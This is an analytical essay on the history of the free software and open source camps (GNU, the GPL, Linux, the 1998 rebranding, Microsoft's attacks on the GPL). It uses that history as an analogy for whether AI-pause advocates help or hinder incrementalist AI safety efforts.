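# What the split between free software and open source suggests about the pause and incrementalist camps in AI safety

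## What split free software from open source, and why compare it with AI safety?

Free software is software that its users may run, study, change and share. The term also names a movement, started by the programmer Richard Stallman in 1983, which holds that users have a moral right to those freedoms. Open source is another name for nearly the same software. A small group chose it in February 1998 because they wanted businesses to adopt the software and expected reliability and cost to persuade companies more readily than freedom would. Both camps still exist, each with its own organisation, the Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative.

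People who work on the risks of advanced AI have divided in a way that looks similar. Some want development of the most capable systems to stop until someone can show that it is safe. Others want development to continue under safeguards that tighten as the systems improve. Both disputes raise the practical question of whether people who refuse to compromise help or hinder those who do. The software dispute is a reasonable place to look for evidence because it is more than 25 years old and its participants kept nearly everything they wrote to each other. *Two Bits* (Kelty, 2008), a scholarly history of free software, calls this habit "archival hubris".

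### Source code and licences

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that a trained person can read and edit. Another program, usually a compiler, turns that text into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer runs. Someone who has only the binary can use the software but will struggle to find out how it works, let alone fix it. *The Open Source Definition* (Perens, 1999) calls having the source code a "necessary preliminary" to repairing or modifying a program.

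Software companies have commonly kept their source code secret. According to Kelty, they did so because secrecy stopped competitors from copying a program and gave its owner some control over the market. Software is proprietary when its owner denies users some or all of the freedoms to run, study, change and share it. The owner can do this by withholding the source or through the licence.

Copyright law lets a program's author decide who may copy and alter it, and a licence is the document that gives other people permission. Even under the most generous licence, the author still owns the program, and Perens stresses that people who have a copy do not. When software is in the public domain, its author has given up the copyright, so anyone may take the program, copyright their own version and make that version proprietary.

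Free software licences differ mainly in the conditions they place on people who change the code and pass it on. A permissive licence, such as the MIT, Apache or BSD licence, sets few conditions and lets others reuse the code in proprietary products. A copyleft licence also requires anyone who distributes a modified program to pass on the same freedoms. The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the main example. Suppose a company takes a free text editor, builds a spelling checker into it and sells the result. Under a permissive licence, the company may keep the spelling checker's source private. Under the GPL, it may charge whatever it likes, but it must give its customers the source of the whole modified editor and let them change and share it. Copyleft depends on copyright, since an author who had given up ownership could not impose the condition.

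### From GNU to Linux

On 27 September 1983 Stallman, then at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, posted a message headed "Free Unix!" to two online newsgroups. He said he would write a complete operating system compatible with Unix, which was already widely used, and let everyone have it. He called it GNU, for "GNU's Not Unix". Stallman (1983), in *Initial Announcement*, justified the project on moral grounds. He held that the golden rule obliged him to share a program he liked with other people who liked it, and that he could not in good conscience sign a software licence that forbade this. He started work in January 1984. The message also promised to give GNU away "free", a wording he called careless in a later footnote. He had meant that nobody would need to pay for permission, but readers thought he meant that copies should cost nothing. This ambiguity was one of the reasons people gave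 in 1998 for dropping the word "free".

Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation in 1985 to support the project and published the first version of the GPL in 1989. The GNU Project counts a program as free if its users have four freedoms: to run it, to study and change its source code, to redistribute exact copies, and to distribute modified versions. By the end of the 1980s the project had written most of the parts of an operating system but still lacked a working kernel, the program that divides the machine's memory and processor time among the others. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, began writing a kernel called Linux in 1991 and put it under the GPL the following year. Together with the GNU programs, it made a complete free operating system, which Stallman calls GNU/Linux and most other people call Linux.

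Torvalds did not share Stallman's view of proprietary software. In February 1996 the two men were the keynote speakers at a Free Software Foundation conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and near the end of it Torvalds said he was a fan of PowerPoint, Microsoft's proprietary slideshow program. *Free as in Freedom* (Williams, 2002), a biography of Stallman, describes how badly the older purists took this. Eric Raymond, a programmer who was there, told Williams that until then people who disagreed with Stallman had not said so in public. Raymond thought the two sides were divided largely by age. Many of the Linux programmers had grown up with proprietary software and saw little point in refusing a good program because of its licence.

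Raymond had contributed to GNU until 1992, when he left over Stallman's way of managing it. In May 1997, at a Linux conference in Bavaria, he gave the first full presentation of "The Cathedral and the Bazaar", a paper in which he tried to explain why Linux worked so well. He credited Torvalds's practice of releasing code early and often to a large crowd of volunteers, who found faults and sent improvements faster than a small planned team could. As Kelty notes, the paper does not discuss freedom or licences, or denounce companies that hoard code. So a case for free software that did not rely on Stallman's ethics was circulating some months before it had a name of its own.

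### The events of 1998

Netscape made the browser that had popularised the web, but by 1997 it was losing users to Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Some of its engineers had been urging managers to publish the browser's source code. Kelty writes that they could show this was good engineering, but not that it was good business. A sales manager, Frank Hecker, wrote up the commercial argument and circulated it to senior management. On 22 January 1998 the company announced that it would release the source of its next browser, Communicator 5.0. The reasons in the press release, which Baker (2008) reprinted in *Anyone remember this?*, were all commercial. Netscape wanted the improvements of thousands of outside programmers, and it wanted its browser on as many machines as possible to help it sell server software to businesses and draw visitors to its website. It was not giving up much revenue, because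 sales of the browser had shrunk from about 45 per cent of the total at the end of 1996 to about 13 per cent a year later.

Netscape promised a licence that would build on the GPL's heritage, but it wrote its own licences, partly because it had already signed contracts with buyers of the non-free code. One of these licences allowed only Netscape to put outsiders' contributions into proprietary products, and Stallman urged people not to use it.

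Netscape's chief executive, Jim Barksdale, told reporters that Raymond's paper had inspired the decision, and Raymond flew to California in early February to advise the company. While he was there, a handful of people met at VA Research, a firm that sold computers with Linux installed, to work out how to get other companies to follow. One of them, Christine Peterson, ran the Foresight Institute, a think tank concerned mainly with nanotechnology, and had thought of the term "open source software" a few days before. She recalls in *How I coined the term 'open source'* (Peterson, 2018) that she doubted programmers would accept a new name from an outsider. An ally, the Linux programmer Todd Anderson, used the phrase while talking about something else, and a few minutes later another person did too, apparently without noticing. By the end of the meeting, the group had loosely agreed on the name.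 It takes up only about a tenth of Peterson's notes, because most of the discussion was about which companies to approach. The Open Source Initiative (2006) dates the meeting to 3 February, but Peterson puts it on 5 February, and Perens also suspects that the earlier date is wrong.

The participants disagree about why the group wanted a new name. Peterson says explicitly that the trouble with "free software" was not its politics but that newcomers thought it was about price. She adds that the usual explanation, "free as in freedom, not free as in beer", turned a conversation about software into one about beer. Raymond's proposal to retire the term, which Choate (1998), in *Open Source Software*, forwarded to a mailing list on 10 February, also cites the confusion over price, but adds that the term made "a lot of corporate types nervous". A year later, Raymond's *The Revenge of the Hackers*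 (1999) blamed politics more than the confusion over price, saying that managers connected free software with communism and hostility to intellectual property.

If Peterson is right, the change of name is only weak evidence about absolutism, because a movement with no moral doctrine would have had the same trouble with the two meanings of "free". In Raymond's account, much of the purpose was to get some distance from Stallman. Probably some people had one motive and some had the other. A comment beneath Peterson's article, evidently by Raymond, endorses her whole account and adds that he had liked the new term partly because it was "ideologically neutral".

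Along with the new name, Raymond had a plan that he openly described as a marketing campaign. Free software's advocates had until then relied on engineers to persuade their bosses. Raymond thought this had failed, and he noted that Netscape had acted only when its chief executive made the decision and imposed it on everyone below him. The campaign would therefore target executives at the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, because these companies held a great deal of money in a few places and the rest of the software industry tended to do what they wanted. To reach the executives, it would court the newspapers and magazines they read, including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Economist* and *Forbes*, and would approach the technical press only as a first step. Linux would be its main example because it had the best-known name and the most developers. Ordinary programmers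 would have to learn which arguments worked on managers.

Raymond and Bruce Perens, a former leader of the Debian project, also meant to register "open source" as a certification mark, so that they could threaten legal action against any vendor that stretched the term to cover proprietary products. According to the GNU Project's *Why “Free Software” is better than “Open Source”*, open source advocates dropped the attempt because the phrase was too descriptive to qualify as a trademark. Raymond took on the job of spokesman himself, and by his own estimate about a third of the press articles on Linux and open source over the next ten months quoted him directly. In late February he and Perens founded the Open Source Initiative to explain and protect the label.

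Tim O'Reilly, a publisher of computer manuals, then called a meeting of leading developers in Palo Alto on 7 April, billed as the "Freeware Summit". *Open Source Summit*, a report Raymond wrote two days later, lists among the guests Torvalds; the inventors of the programming languages Perl, Tcl and Python; the developers of sendmail, which carried much of the internet's email, and BIND, which looked up internet addresses; a representative of the Apache web server; two people from Netscape; and several others, but not Stallman.

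Accounts of that omission differ. O'Reilly told Williams that he had planned a local gathering of west-coast developers, that he had never met Stallman, and that he had found him inflexible by email. He instead invited John Gilmore and Michael Tiemann to speak for the GNU tradition. Both cared about the GPL and were founders of Cygnus, which sold support for free software. Stallman and O'Reilly had also quarrelled, because Stallman thought that manuals for free software should be free to copy and modify, and O'Reilly sold manuals. O'Reilly later said he wished he had invited Stallman. Raymond says he argued for including Stallman and lost. Perens stayed away because Stallman had not been invited. Kelty, however, writes that the organisers left Stallman out partly because he was so central.

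The guests voted on a common name for their kind of software. By O'Reilly's count, nine of the fifteen chose "open source" over "free software" and "sourceware", and the rest agreed to use it when the group met reporters that afternoon. Raymond wrote that the label implied an intention to win over the corporate world for "economic, self-interested, non-ideological reasons".

Raymond reported in his February proposal that Stallman would use the new term, though not exclusively, if its definition was no weaker than Debian's existing guidelines. The definition met that condition more or less to the letter, but by the end of 1998 Stallman had decided against the term because, according to Williams, he thought it encouraged speakers to play down freedom.

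### How far the two definitions overlap

Debian is a volunteer project that assembles the Linux kernel, GNU programs and much other software into a system people can install. In 1997 its developers needed a rule for deciding which programs were free enough to include. Perens drafted guidelines, the others revised them by email for a month, and the project ratified them on 5 July as part of its Social Contract (Debian, 1997). When Raymond approached him about the Open Source Initiative the following February, Perens proposed using the same text. He removed the references to Debian, and the guidelines became the Open Source Definition, which Raymond describes as a copy of Debian's guidelines.

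The two documents have the same clauses in the same order, mostly in the same words. Debian's rule that a licence must not be specific to Debian becomes a rule that it must not be specific to a product. The version that Perens printed in 1999 is a little stricter about source code. If a program comes without its source, people must be able to download it without charge, and deliberately obscured code does not count. Both documents say that a licence must allow people to distribute modified versions under the original terms, but neither says that it must require them to. The GPL and the BSD licence therefore both qualify, and both documents include them among the examples at the end. The open source camp's definition thus covers copyleft licences, although people sometimes suppose that "open source" excludes software under the GPL.

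Stallman arguably approved of the definition too. Perens recalls sending him the Debian guidelines and being told they were "a good definition of Free Software". Perens had based them on the licences that Debian's programs already carried, including Stallman's GPL, because he did not have the Free Software Foundation's own list of freedoms to hand.

Stallman writes in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* that, as far as he knows, all released free source code would qualify as open source, and that nearly all open source software is free. He names a few exceptions. The licence of Open Watcom, a set of compilers, forbids making a modified version and using it privately. Trademark conditions can stop people from selling copies of a program even when its copyright licence allows it. The exception he regards as serious concerns devices that check for a manufacturer's signature before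 running a program. The owner of such a device can read and change the source code but cannot usefully run the changed version. Many Android products work this way. The Open Source Definition doesn't rule this out, because it sets conditions on the licence of the source code.

The two camps differed in their reasons. Stallman sees proprietary software as a social problem and free software as the remedy, while the open source camp, as he describes it, sees proprietary software as an inferior solution to a practical problem. In the GNU Project essay, he writes that the two camps disagree on basic principles but "agree more or less on the practical recommendations", and that proprietary software is the enemy of both. People with other loyalties said much the same, which suggests he was not just being diplomatic. Kelty found identical practices, licences and tools on both sides. He thought this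 unusual because most social movements hold together through a shared cause, and here people shared the practice first. Perens (1999) went further in *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again*, writing that the two names stood for the same thing and that nobody should have let a schism develop. He wrote this in February, a year after he had announced open source to the world, and had by then parted from the Open Source Initiative.

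The two camps' different reasons lead to different responses when a proprietary program is better. Stallman imagines an open source enthusiast who is surprised that the developers did so well without volunteers and asks for a copy. He imagines a free software activist who turns the program down, makes do with something else and supports a free replacement. In that sense, free software was the movement's absolutist wing, which would not trade its principle for influence, and open source was the pragmatic wing, which would settle for less to get results. An absolutist in this sense can still accept gradual progress. At a trade show in 1999, Stallman told other programmers that a person can reach a goal one step at a time. In the remarks that Williams quotes, his objection was to half measures after which nobody takes another step. He was also content for companies to help, as long as the movement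 did not change its aims to attract them.

### The two AI safety camps and the meaning of "help or hinder"

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Pause advocates want to halt or ban the development of frontier AI (the most capable models), usually by law or treaty, until someone can show that it is safe. Incrementalists want to reduce the risk step by step while development continues. One of their main tools is the responsible scaling policy (RSP), in which a developer publicly commits to stronger safeguards for more capable models. The AI company Anthropic published the first RSP in 2023. In this comparison, pause advocates correspond to the Free Software Foundation and incrementalists to the Open Source Initiative. The comparison is inexact in at least one way, because Stallman and Raymond wanted programmers to do much the same work for different reasons,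 whereas pause advocates want AI laboratories to stop work that incrementalists want them to do more carefully.

"Did the absolutists help or hinder?" sounds like one question, but people use it to ask three, and the answers need not agree.

The absolutists increased the pragmatists' influence in software if Raymond and his allies got further with companies than they would have if Stallman had never started GNU. The programs and licences that the open source camp inherited helped it, but the name "free software" may have hurt it with executives. We can't observe what would have happened without GNU, so any answer will be partly a guess.

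The pragmatists could have gained all the influence they hoped for without doing much to advance the absolutists' aims. Stallman wanted people to give up proprietary software and to care about their freedom as users. If a bank moves its servers to Linux because Linux is cheap, but runs proprietary software on every desk, that is a clear success by Raymond's standard, while Stallman would consider it a first step at best and want to know whether the bank will take another.

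Did the movement as a whole gain from having both wings? Answering this requires a measure of success, such as the amount of free software in use, and the two wings may not agree on one. The question also covers outcomes that the other two miss. One wing might lose followers to the other while the movement as a whole grew, or both might spend effort on the quarrel that they could have spent against proprietary software.

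The same separation applies to AI. If protests for a pause made a company's safety staff look moderate, and the company adopted a stricter scaling policy as a result, the pause advocates would have increased the incrementalists' influence. A pause might be no closer, or even further away if the policy persuaded lawmakers that the risk was under control. Whether the risk had fallen would depend on what the policy made the company do.

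The answers for software carry over to AI safety only in part, because an analogy is evidence only where the same mechanism operates in both cases. It isn't enough that both movements have a strict wing and an accommodating one. The GNU project wrote programs that companies could use regardless of what they thought of its ethics. If that is how the absolutists helped, the software case applies to AI only to the extent that pause advocates also produce something incrementalists can use. If the absolutists instead did harm because executives associated "free software" with communism, the question for AI is whether companies and lawmakers who dislike the call for a pause also hold it against incrementalists.

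## What did open source gain from free software?

When Raymond and his allies set out to win over companies in February 1998, they already had an operating system to demonstrate and a licence that companies had reluctantly obeyed. They also had written criteria for which programs qualified, and many programmers who were used to sharing code. Free software's absolutists had supplied much of this, which is the main evidence that they helped the pragmatists.

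### Working code

GNU began with tools for making other programs. Stallman released a text editor, GNU Emacs, in 1985 and a compiler, GCC, in 1987. The compiler mattered most to later programmers. If every compiler had been proprietary, programmers could still have traded source code, but each would have had to buy a compiler before testing a change.

Torvalds built Linux with GCC. When he announced it to a newsgroup in August 1991, he reported that it already ran GCC and Bash, the GNU program that interprets a user's typed commands. *Open Sources* (DiBona, Ockman and Stone, 1999), a collection of essays by the movement's leading figures, describes this as bootstrapping, because GNU's programs helped Torvalds create the free system that GNU had wanted to run them on. The method Raymond admired in Linux also depended on GCC. A crowd of volunteers can find and fix a program's faults only if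 each of them can compile it, and GCC let them do so at no charge.

People who did not share GNU's ethics also used its tools. The BSD systems, which were free Unix systems under permissive licences, used GCC as their standard compiler for about two decades. Cygnus had been selling support for GCC since 1989, so by 1998 the open source campaign could cite a company that gave away its main product and made its money from support.

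Free software had also reached many companies before the campaign did. According to DiBona and colleagues, students who had learned computer science under GNU's influence took jobs in industry and brought free software with them, often without their employers noticing. They used it because they thought the code was better. If that is right, Raymond was promoting free software to executives whose engineers already used it.

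The open source campaign could also cite successful software that neither came from GNU nor used the GPL. In early 1999 the Apache web server ran more than half of all websites, sendmail held about 80 per cent of the mail server market, and nearly everyone on the internet depended on BIND. Without Stallman, Raymond would still have had these programs to cite, but he would probably have lacked Linux, his main example.

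### Copyleft as a commitment

Programmers can also share code under a permissive licence, so the GPL's separate contribution must come from requiring them to share. Economists would call this requirement a commitment device, a way for people to bind their own future choices so that others can rely on them.

Two hypothetical rival firms sell products built on the same free program. Each writes one improvement, which costs it 3 and is worth 5 to any firm that has it. A firm with more improvements than its rival also takes sales worth 2 from that rival. If both firms share, each has two improvements worth 10 in total, less the 3 it spent, and nets 7. If firm A withholds its improvement while using firm B's, A has both improvements and the extra sales, and nets 9. B has only its own improvement and loses those sales, so it nets 0. If both withhold, each nets 2.

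| | Firm B shares | Firm B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A shares | A nets 7, B nets 7 | A nets 0, B nets 9 |
| Firm A withholds | A nets 9, B nets 0 | A nets 2, B nets 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by withholding. It gets 9 instead of 7 if B shares, and 2 instead of 0 if B withholds. B faces the same choice, so under a permissive licence two self-interested firms end up with 2 each when they could have had 7 each. An informal promise to share would not help much, because each firm would gain by breaking it. Copyleft forbids firms to distribute the improved program while keeping the improvement's source private. A firm that does so anyway infringes copyright, and the copyright holder can sue. Each firm can accept the restriction because it also binds the other.

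The result depends on how much a firm gains from having something its rival lacks. Keeping a private version may also cost money, since the firm must refit its improvement every time the shared program changes. If refitting costs more than 2, both firms will share even if the licence doesn't require it. This may be why many companies contribute to permissively licensed projects such as Apache. Copyleft also doesn't make anyone write an improvement in the first place. If each improvement cost 6, both firms would be better off if both wrote one, but each would do better still by waiting for the other, and copyleft would not change that.

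A firm can also leave. If A could net 8 by building on other code, it would, because sharing under copyleft nets it only 7. B would then have just its own improvement, worth 2 after costs. Something like this happened to GCC. After the Free Software Foundation moved it to a stricter version of the GPL in 2007, Apple stopped adopting new releases and funded the development of Clang, a permissively licensed compiler. Apple also had technical reasons, but a company that can pay for a replacement has much less need to accept the license's terms.

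GCC had been in a stronger position in the late 1980s, when there was no comparable free compiler. By Stallman's account, the computer company NeXT extended GCC to handle the programming language Objective-C and hoped to keep its extension proprietary by shipping it as a separate binary for users to combine with the rest. The foundation's lawyer said the GPL did not allow this, and NeXT released the source. So when the open source camp adopted the GPL as one of its approved licences, companies had already complied with its terms when challenged, although no court enforced it until one in Munich did in 2004.

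### Linux and the BSD systems

If copyleft holds companies together in this way, Linux should have done better than similar systems under permissive licences. It did, becoming the usual choice for servers and the basis of Android while the BSD systems kept a much smaller following. Defenders of the GPL can credit the licence for this. Red Hat, SuSE and other companies that sold Linux had to publish the source of any changes they made to the kernel, so competitors could use those changes and Torvalds could add them to the main version. A company that built a product on BSD could keep its changes private, and some did.

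A lawsuit makes this comparison hard to interpret. The University of California at Berkeley had developed its version of Unix, BSD, from AT&T's code, and its programmers gradually replaced that code with their own. In June 1991 they published a nearly complete system under a permissive licence. Bill Jolitz, who had worked on BSD, filled in the missing files and in 1992 released 386BSD, a version for ordinary PCs. A company called BSDI sold a commercial version. That year AT&T's subsidiary Unix System Laboratories sued BSDI, and later the university, alleging that the system still contained its code and trade secrets. The parties settled in early 1994. The university had to remove three of about 18,000 files and make minor changes to some others.

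For nearly two years, anyone choosing a free Unix for a PC had to consider that a court might block the distribution of BSD. Linux did not carry this risk, because Torvalds had written his kernel from scratch. It reached version 1.0 in March 1994, three months before Berkeley published its cleaned-up code. Those years probably mattered a good deal, because programmers tend to write for the system that other people already use, so an early lead can grow even after its cause has gone.

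Linux therefore had copyleft, which may have been an advantage, while its main rival was in court, so comparing these two projects alone cannot separate the effect of the licence from that of the lawsuit. The comparison is harder still because Torvalds accepted outsiders' changes quickly, while users of 386BSD grew so impatient with Jolitz that they started their own versions. Torvalds told an interviewer in 1993 that he would probably never have begun Linux if 386BSD had been available, which suggests that timing could have decided the outcome before licences had any effect.

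Studies of larger numbers of projects do not settle the question either. A review of research on open source development by Crowston et al. reports conflicting results. One study found that projects on Freshmeat, a software directory, gained popularity faster if their licences were less restrictive. Another, of 62 projects on the hosting site SourceForge, found that the copyleft ones had more developers and higher productivity. Two further studies found better results under permissive licences, including much higher output per contributor in one of them. Because projects choose their own licences, even a consistent pattern might have reflected differences between the projects rather than the effects of the licences.

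Copyleft probably helped keep competing vendors working on one version of Linux. Apache's success without copyleft counts against the broader claim that Linux would have failed without it.

### A definition that companies want to meet

The open source camp took its definition almost unchanged from Debian, and Stallman regards it as an indirect descendant of his own criteria for free software. Adopting an existing definition saved some months of argument. It also gave the new label a fairly demanding standard from the start, when the camp was courting companies that would have liked a looser one.

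Two recent cases show the value of meeting that standard. Elastic makes the search engine Elasticsearch, and Redis makes the database Redis, which keeps its data in memory for speed. Both programs began under permissive licences. Cloud providers, especially Amazon, then sold them as services, competing with the companies that paid for most of the development. Elastic changed its licence in 2021 and Redis in 2024. The new terms let anyone read the source but restricted how cloud providers could use it, and the Open Source Initiative did not accept them as open source. The cloud providers took the last open versions and continued Elasticsearch as OpenSearch and Redis as Valkey.

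Elastic resumed offering an open source licence in August 2024, and Redis did so in May 2025. *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, counts them among the notable returns to open source. Both chose the Affero GPL (AGPL), a copyleft licence from the Free Software Foundation. Under the ordinary GPL, a cloud provider that modifies a program and runs it on its own servers need not publish its changes, because it does not distribute the program. The AGPL requires the provider to offer the modified source to the people who use the program over the network.

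The two companies gave similar reasons. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, said the restrictive licence had worked, because Amazon was now committed to its own version and customers no longer confused the two products. He wanted to call Elasticsearch open source again without anyone disputing it. Rowan Trollope, the chief executive of Redis, said his company's licence change had also achieved its purpose with the cloud providers, but admitted it had damaged relations with the Redis community. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and had recently rejoined the company, argued internally for an open source licence and wanted one for his own new code.

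Neither program had used copyleft before, although people sometimes describe this as a return to it. The companies wanted the open source label back, and from the licences that qualified they chose one that would still deter their largest competitors. They found two parts of free software's inheritance useful for reasons that had nothing to do with users' freedom. This is only a modest vindication of free software, because most projects now choose permissive licences and both companies kept their restrictive terms as an alternative for customers who prefer them. Both also require outside contributors to grant them broad rights over their code. This lets the companies offer the code on other terms while everyone else must follow the AGPL, like a commitment that binds only one of the two firms in the example.

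### How much the believers contributed

The fullest early evidence on programmers' motives comes from *Why Hackers Do What They Do* (Lakhani and Wolf 2005), a survey of developers on SourceForge, which listed 26,245 active projects in the autumn of 2001. Lakhani and Wolf excluded projects with only one developer and those at too early a stage to have much code. They wrote to the developers of a random tenth of the remaining unfinished or stable projects, and in April 2002 to the developers of projects listed as mature. About a third replied, giving 684 usable responses from 287 projects.

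Each developer could choose up to three reasons for contributing to a particular project. The most common single reason, chosen by 44.9 per cent, was that the code was intellectually stimulating to write. Counting work and other uses together, 58.7 per cent needed the program themselves. About 41 per cent wanted to improve their skills, 33.1 per cent believed that source code should be open, and 28.6 per cent felt obliged to give something back. Only 11.3 per cent said they disliked proprietary software and wanted to defeat it.

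Stallman cites the survey as evidence that a considerable fraction of developers believe software should be free, and he points out that SourceForge did nothing to encourage that view. But the answer "source code should be open" is broader than his doctrine, since someone who only thinks that open code is better engineering could also have chosen it. The wish to defeat proprietary software is closer to what he teaches, so perhaps between a ninth and a third of contributors had motives similar to his.

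Lakhani and Wolf sorted the respondents into four groups by motive. The smallest, 19 per cent of the sample, consisted mainly of people moved by obligation and belief. In that group, 83 per cent felt that they owed something to the community and 64 per cent thought code should be open. Losing a fifth of its volunteers would have been a noticeable loss for the movement, but the believers do not seem to have worked harder than the others. Feeling creative had the largest positive effect on the hours people spent on a project, about twice that of being paid or of liking the team. Concern for one's reputation had a smaller effect, and belief in open code was not a significant predictor. All the factors together explained only 18 per cent of the variation in hours.

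Belief might still affect how well people work together. In *The Impact of Ideology on Effectiveness in Open Source Software Development Teams*, Stewart and Gosain (2006) combined a survey with SourceForge project records. They divided the community's ideology into values such as sharing and helping, beliefs about freedom and about how good software gets made, and norms such as giving credit and not splitting a project into rival versions. Their four measures of effectiveness covered both the contributions a team attracted and the work it completed. They concluded that adherence to the ideology made teams more effective overall, partly because members trusted each other and communicated well.

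The details give the absolutists less support. *The Impact of Ideology Misfit on Open Source Software Communities and Companies* (Daniel, Maruping and colleagues, 2018) summarises the same results as better communication and more trust, but fewer completed tasks. *Les impacts de l'idéologie sur l'efficacité des projets Open Source* (Routier, 2006), a short notice of a 2005 draft of Stewart and Gosain's paper, reports that belief in software freedom was the only component of the ideology with purely negative effects. The draft's explanation was that strong believers joined many projects and concentrated on none. This second-hand report of an unfinished paper deserves limited weight, and if the explanation is right, the work one team lost may have benefited another. Stallman and Raymond also agreed on much of what helped the teams, such as sharing, giving credit and staying together.

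Later research is mixed. Of the studies that Daniel and colleagues list, some found that developers with stronger ideological commitment contributed more, one found no effect, and one found that they put in less effort. Their own survey covered 186 company employees who worked on GNOME, a free desktop for Linux. Employees who held the ideology more strongly than the people around them were less committed to their company and to the project. Ideological commitment may therefore have helped early projects, where many developers shared it, more than later ones staffed largely by companies.

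### Did these gains need absolutism?

A sceptic could say that what open source inherited was the work of good programmers, some of whom happened to be absolutists. The best evidence for this view is Berkeley, whose programmers produced nearly all of a free operating system without holding that proprietary software was wrong. The people behind Apache and BIND didn't need Stallman's ethics either. Conviction also didn't guarantee results, since GNU still had no usable kernel when Torvalds, a student with no particular doctrine, wrote one.

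It is hard to see why someone without Stallman's convictions would have started GNU in 1984. Unix already came with a compiler and the other usual tools. Rewriting them would take years and at first yield only what people already had, so it made sense mainly to someone who refused to use the originals. When Berkeley published its nearly complete system in 1991, it compiled it with GCC, GNU's compiler. The GPL also looks like an absolutist's invention, since a programmer who mainly wanted more users would have had little reason to add a condition that put some of them off. Absolutism seems less necessary for the Open Source Definition, which Perens wrote for a practical purpose, and for the supply of developers, most of whom had other motives.

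So absolutism was probably necessary for the most important gains, at least for getting them when open source needed them. Those gains came from supplying tools rather than from making moderates look reasonable. Researchers who study social movements call the latter a positive radical flank effect, in which people who dislike a radical group's demands become more willing to deal with a moderate group. That effect works only if the audience knows about the radicals, whereas a bank that installed Linux in 1999 benefited from GCC even if nobody there had heard of Stallman.

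The nearest thing to a flank effect in the early history of open source was a change to the licence of Qt, a mature but proprietary library from the Norwegian company Troll Tech. A project called KDE was using Qt to build a graphical desktop for Linux. In 1997 other programmers refused to depend on Qt and began GNOME, as part of the GNU Project, with a less mature library that was entirely free. Troll Tech then changed Qt's licence to one that met the Open Source Definition. DiBona and colleagues credit the arrival of open source, which gave the company a respectable position between the GPL and its old terms. This fits the pattern of a flank effect, with an uncompromising group on one side and a moderate standard for the company to accept. But GNOME was also a competing desktop, and Troll Tech stood to lose its users to it.

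## What did free software's absolutism cost open source?

The open source campaign inherited free software's reputation along with its code. Raymond wrote in 1999 that the term "free software" had done the movement "tremendous damage" because of what business people took it to mean. If he was right, the absolutists had been putting companies off software they had done much to write.

### Raymond's argument about the name

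Raymond thought the two meanings of "free" had done less damage than the term's association with communism and hostility to intellectual property. The Free Software Foundation could fairly answer that copyleft relies on copyright and that the GPL lets anyone charge for copies. Raymond accepted that the foundation did not oppose all intellectual property, but he thought its actual position "didn't matter" and that what counted was the impression its advocacy had left on the trade press and the corporate world. A manager who already thinks of free software as radical politics is unlikely to read the foundation's essays to check.

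This argument holds even if Stallman was right about everything. It also explains how his reputation could hurt programmers who had nothing to do with him. Before 1998, "free software" was the only widely used name for what they did, so an executive who had heard of Stallman might assume he represented them all.

Raymond thought the doctrine had done harm inside the movement too. He had expected trouble persuading programmers to adopt the new label, but by his account a healthy majority were using it within six weeks of the naming meeting. He attributed this to "pent-up demand" for a less doctrinaire message than the foundation's. Companies soon followed. In May 1998 Corel announced a network computer that ran Linux, and in mid-July the database companies Oracle and Informix committed to Linux, three months earlier than he had expected. In Raymond's telling, a few months of better marketing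 had overcome a prejudice that had held back programmers like him for twenty years.

He was the new name's chief spokesman, so he was hardly neutral. The passage also doesn't name any company that had rejected free software because of its politics.

### Microsoft's campaign against the GPL

Microsoft's attacks are a partial test of Raymond's theory. If the trouble came from the name "free software", the name "open source" should have given the pragmatists some protection.

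Microsoft took the software seriously under either name. In October 1998 Raymond obtained and published an internal Microsoft strategy memo, now known as *Halloween Document I* (1998), on how the company might respond to Linux and open source. The public attacks came later. The Register's *MS' Ballmer* reports that in July 2000 Steve Ballmer, the chief executive, told financial analysts that Linux had "the characteristics of communism", more than two years after the campaign had set out to get rid of that association. Linux's creator had no objection to proprietary software. Ballmer was struck that Linux cost nothing and that no company owned it, and a new name could not change either fact.

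In February 2001 another Microsoft executive, Jim Allchin, said that open source threatened intellectual property rights and that policymakers needed to understand the threat. In a reply quoted in The Register's *Open Source ‘stifles’ innovation*, Brian Behlendorf, who ran an open source company, complained that Microsoft was portraying the open source community as people who insisted that all software be free. This is good evidence for Raymond's side, because an opponent was attributing something like the absolutists' position to the pragmatists.

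The best-known attack was a speech at New York University on 3 May 2001. In *Prepared Text of Remarks by Craig Mundie, Microsoft Senior Vice President*, Mundie (2001) granted that open source had some benefits, such as better feedback and debugging, but said that open source as a whole produced incompatible versions of programs, carried security risks and sometimes forced intellectual property into the public domain. He criticized the GPL most harshly, calling it "viral" because its terms extend to any program that includes GPL code. He said a company that used such code would have to give away its most valuable product, as many failed internet firms had done.

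Ballmer did not distinguish free software from open source. On 1 June he called Linux "a cancer" and said that anyone who used any open source software had to make the rest of their software open source. The Register's *Ballmer* pointed out that the GPL does not apply to the separate programs a company sells. Many open source licences never require other software to be made open source. Raymond replied in Linux Journal's *Telling Lies* that about 60 per cent of websites ran on Apache and that nobody had ever had to open their own software as a result.

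By late July Microsoft had narrowed its message. On 26 July Mundie emailed all the company's staff to explain how they should answer questions. *Mundie Clarifies Open Source Position* (pudge, 2001) reproduces the email. Mundie wrote that Microsoft was worried about one licence, the GPL, and was not criticising the open source community. He contrasted the GPL with FreeBSD's permissive licence.

So Microsoft's attacks fell on both camps for at least the first half of 2001, and its official line spared "open source" only after that. The change was of limited use to Raymond's camp because its main example, Linux, was under the GPL. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2001) observed that Linux was the software attracting developers and hardware makers at the time. Microsoft probably targeted the GPL partly because Linux, its most threatening competitor, used it.

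Copyleft gave Microsoft an argument that it could not have made against a permissive licence, and in that sense the absolutists exposed their allies to attack. But Microsoft also had a commercial reason to dislike copyleft, because it stopped the company from building other people's code into a proprietary Windows. *Free Software Leaders Stand Together* (Perens, 2001), a joint reply by leaders of both camps on 15 May, made a similar point. It said that Microsoft's strategy was to take open projects and standards and add incompatible features that only Microsoft controlled, and that with GPL code it would have to publish those additions. On this view, some of Microsoft's hostility was a sign that the licence worked.

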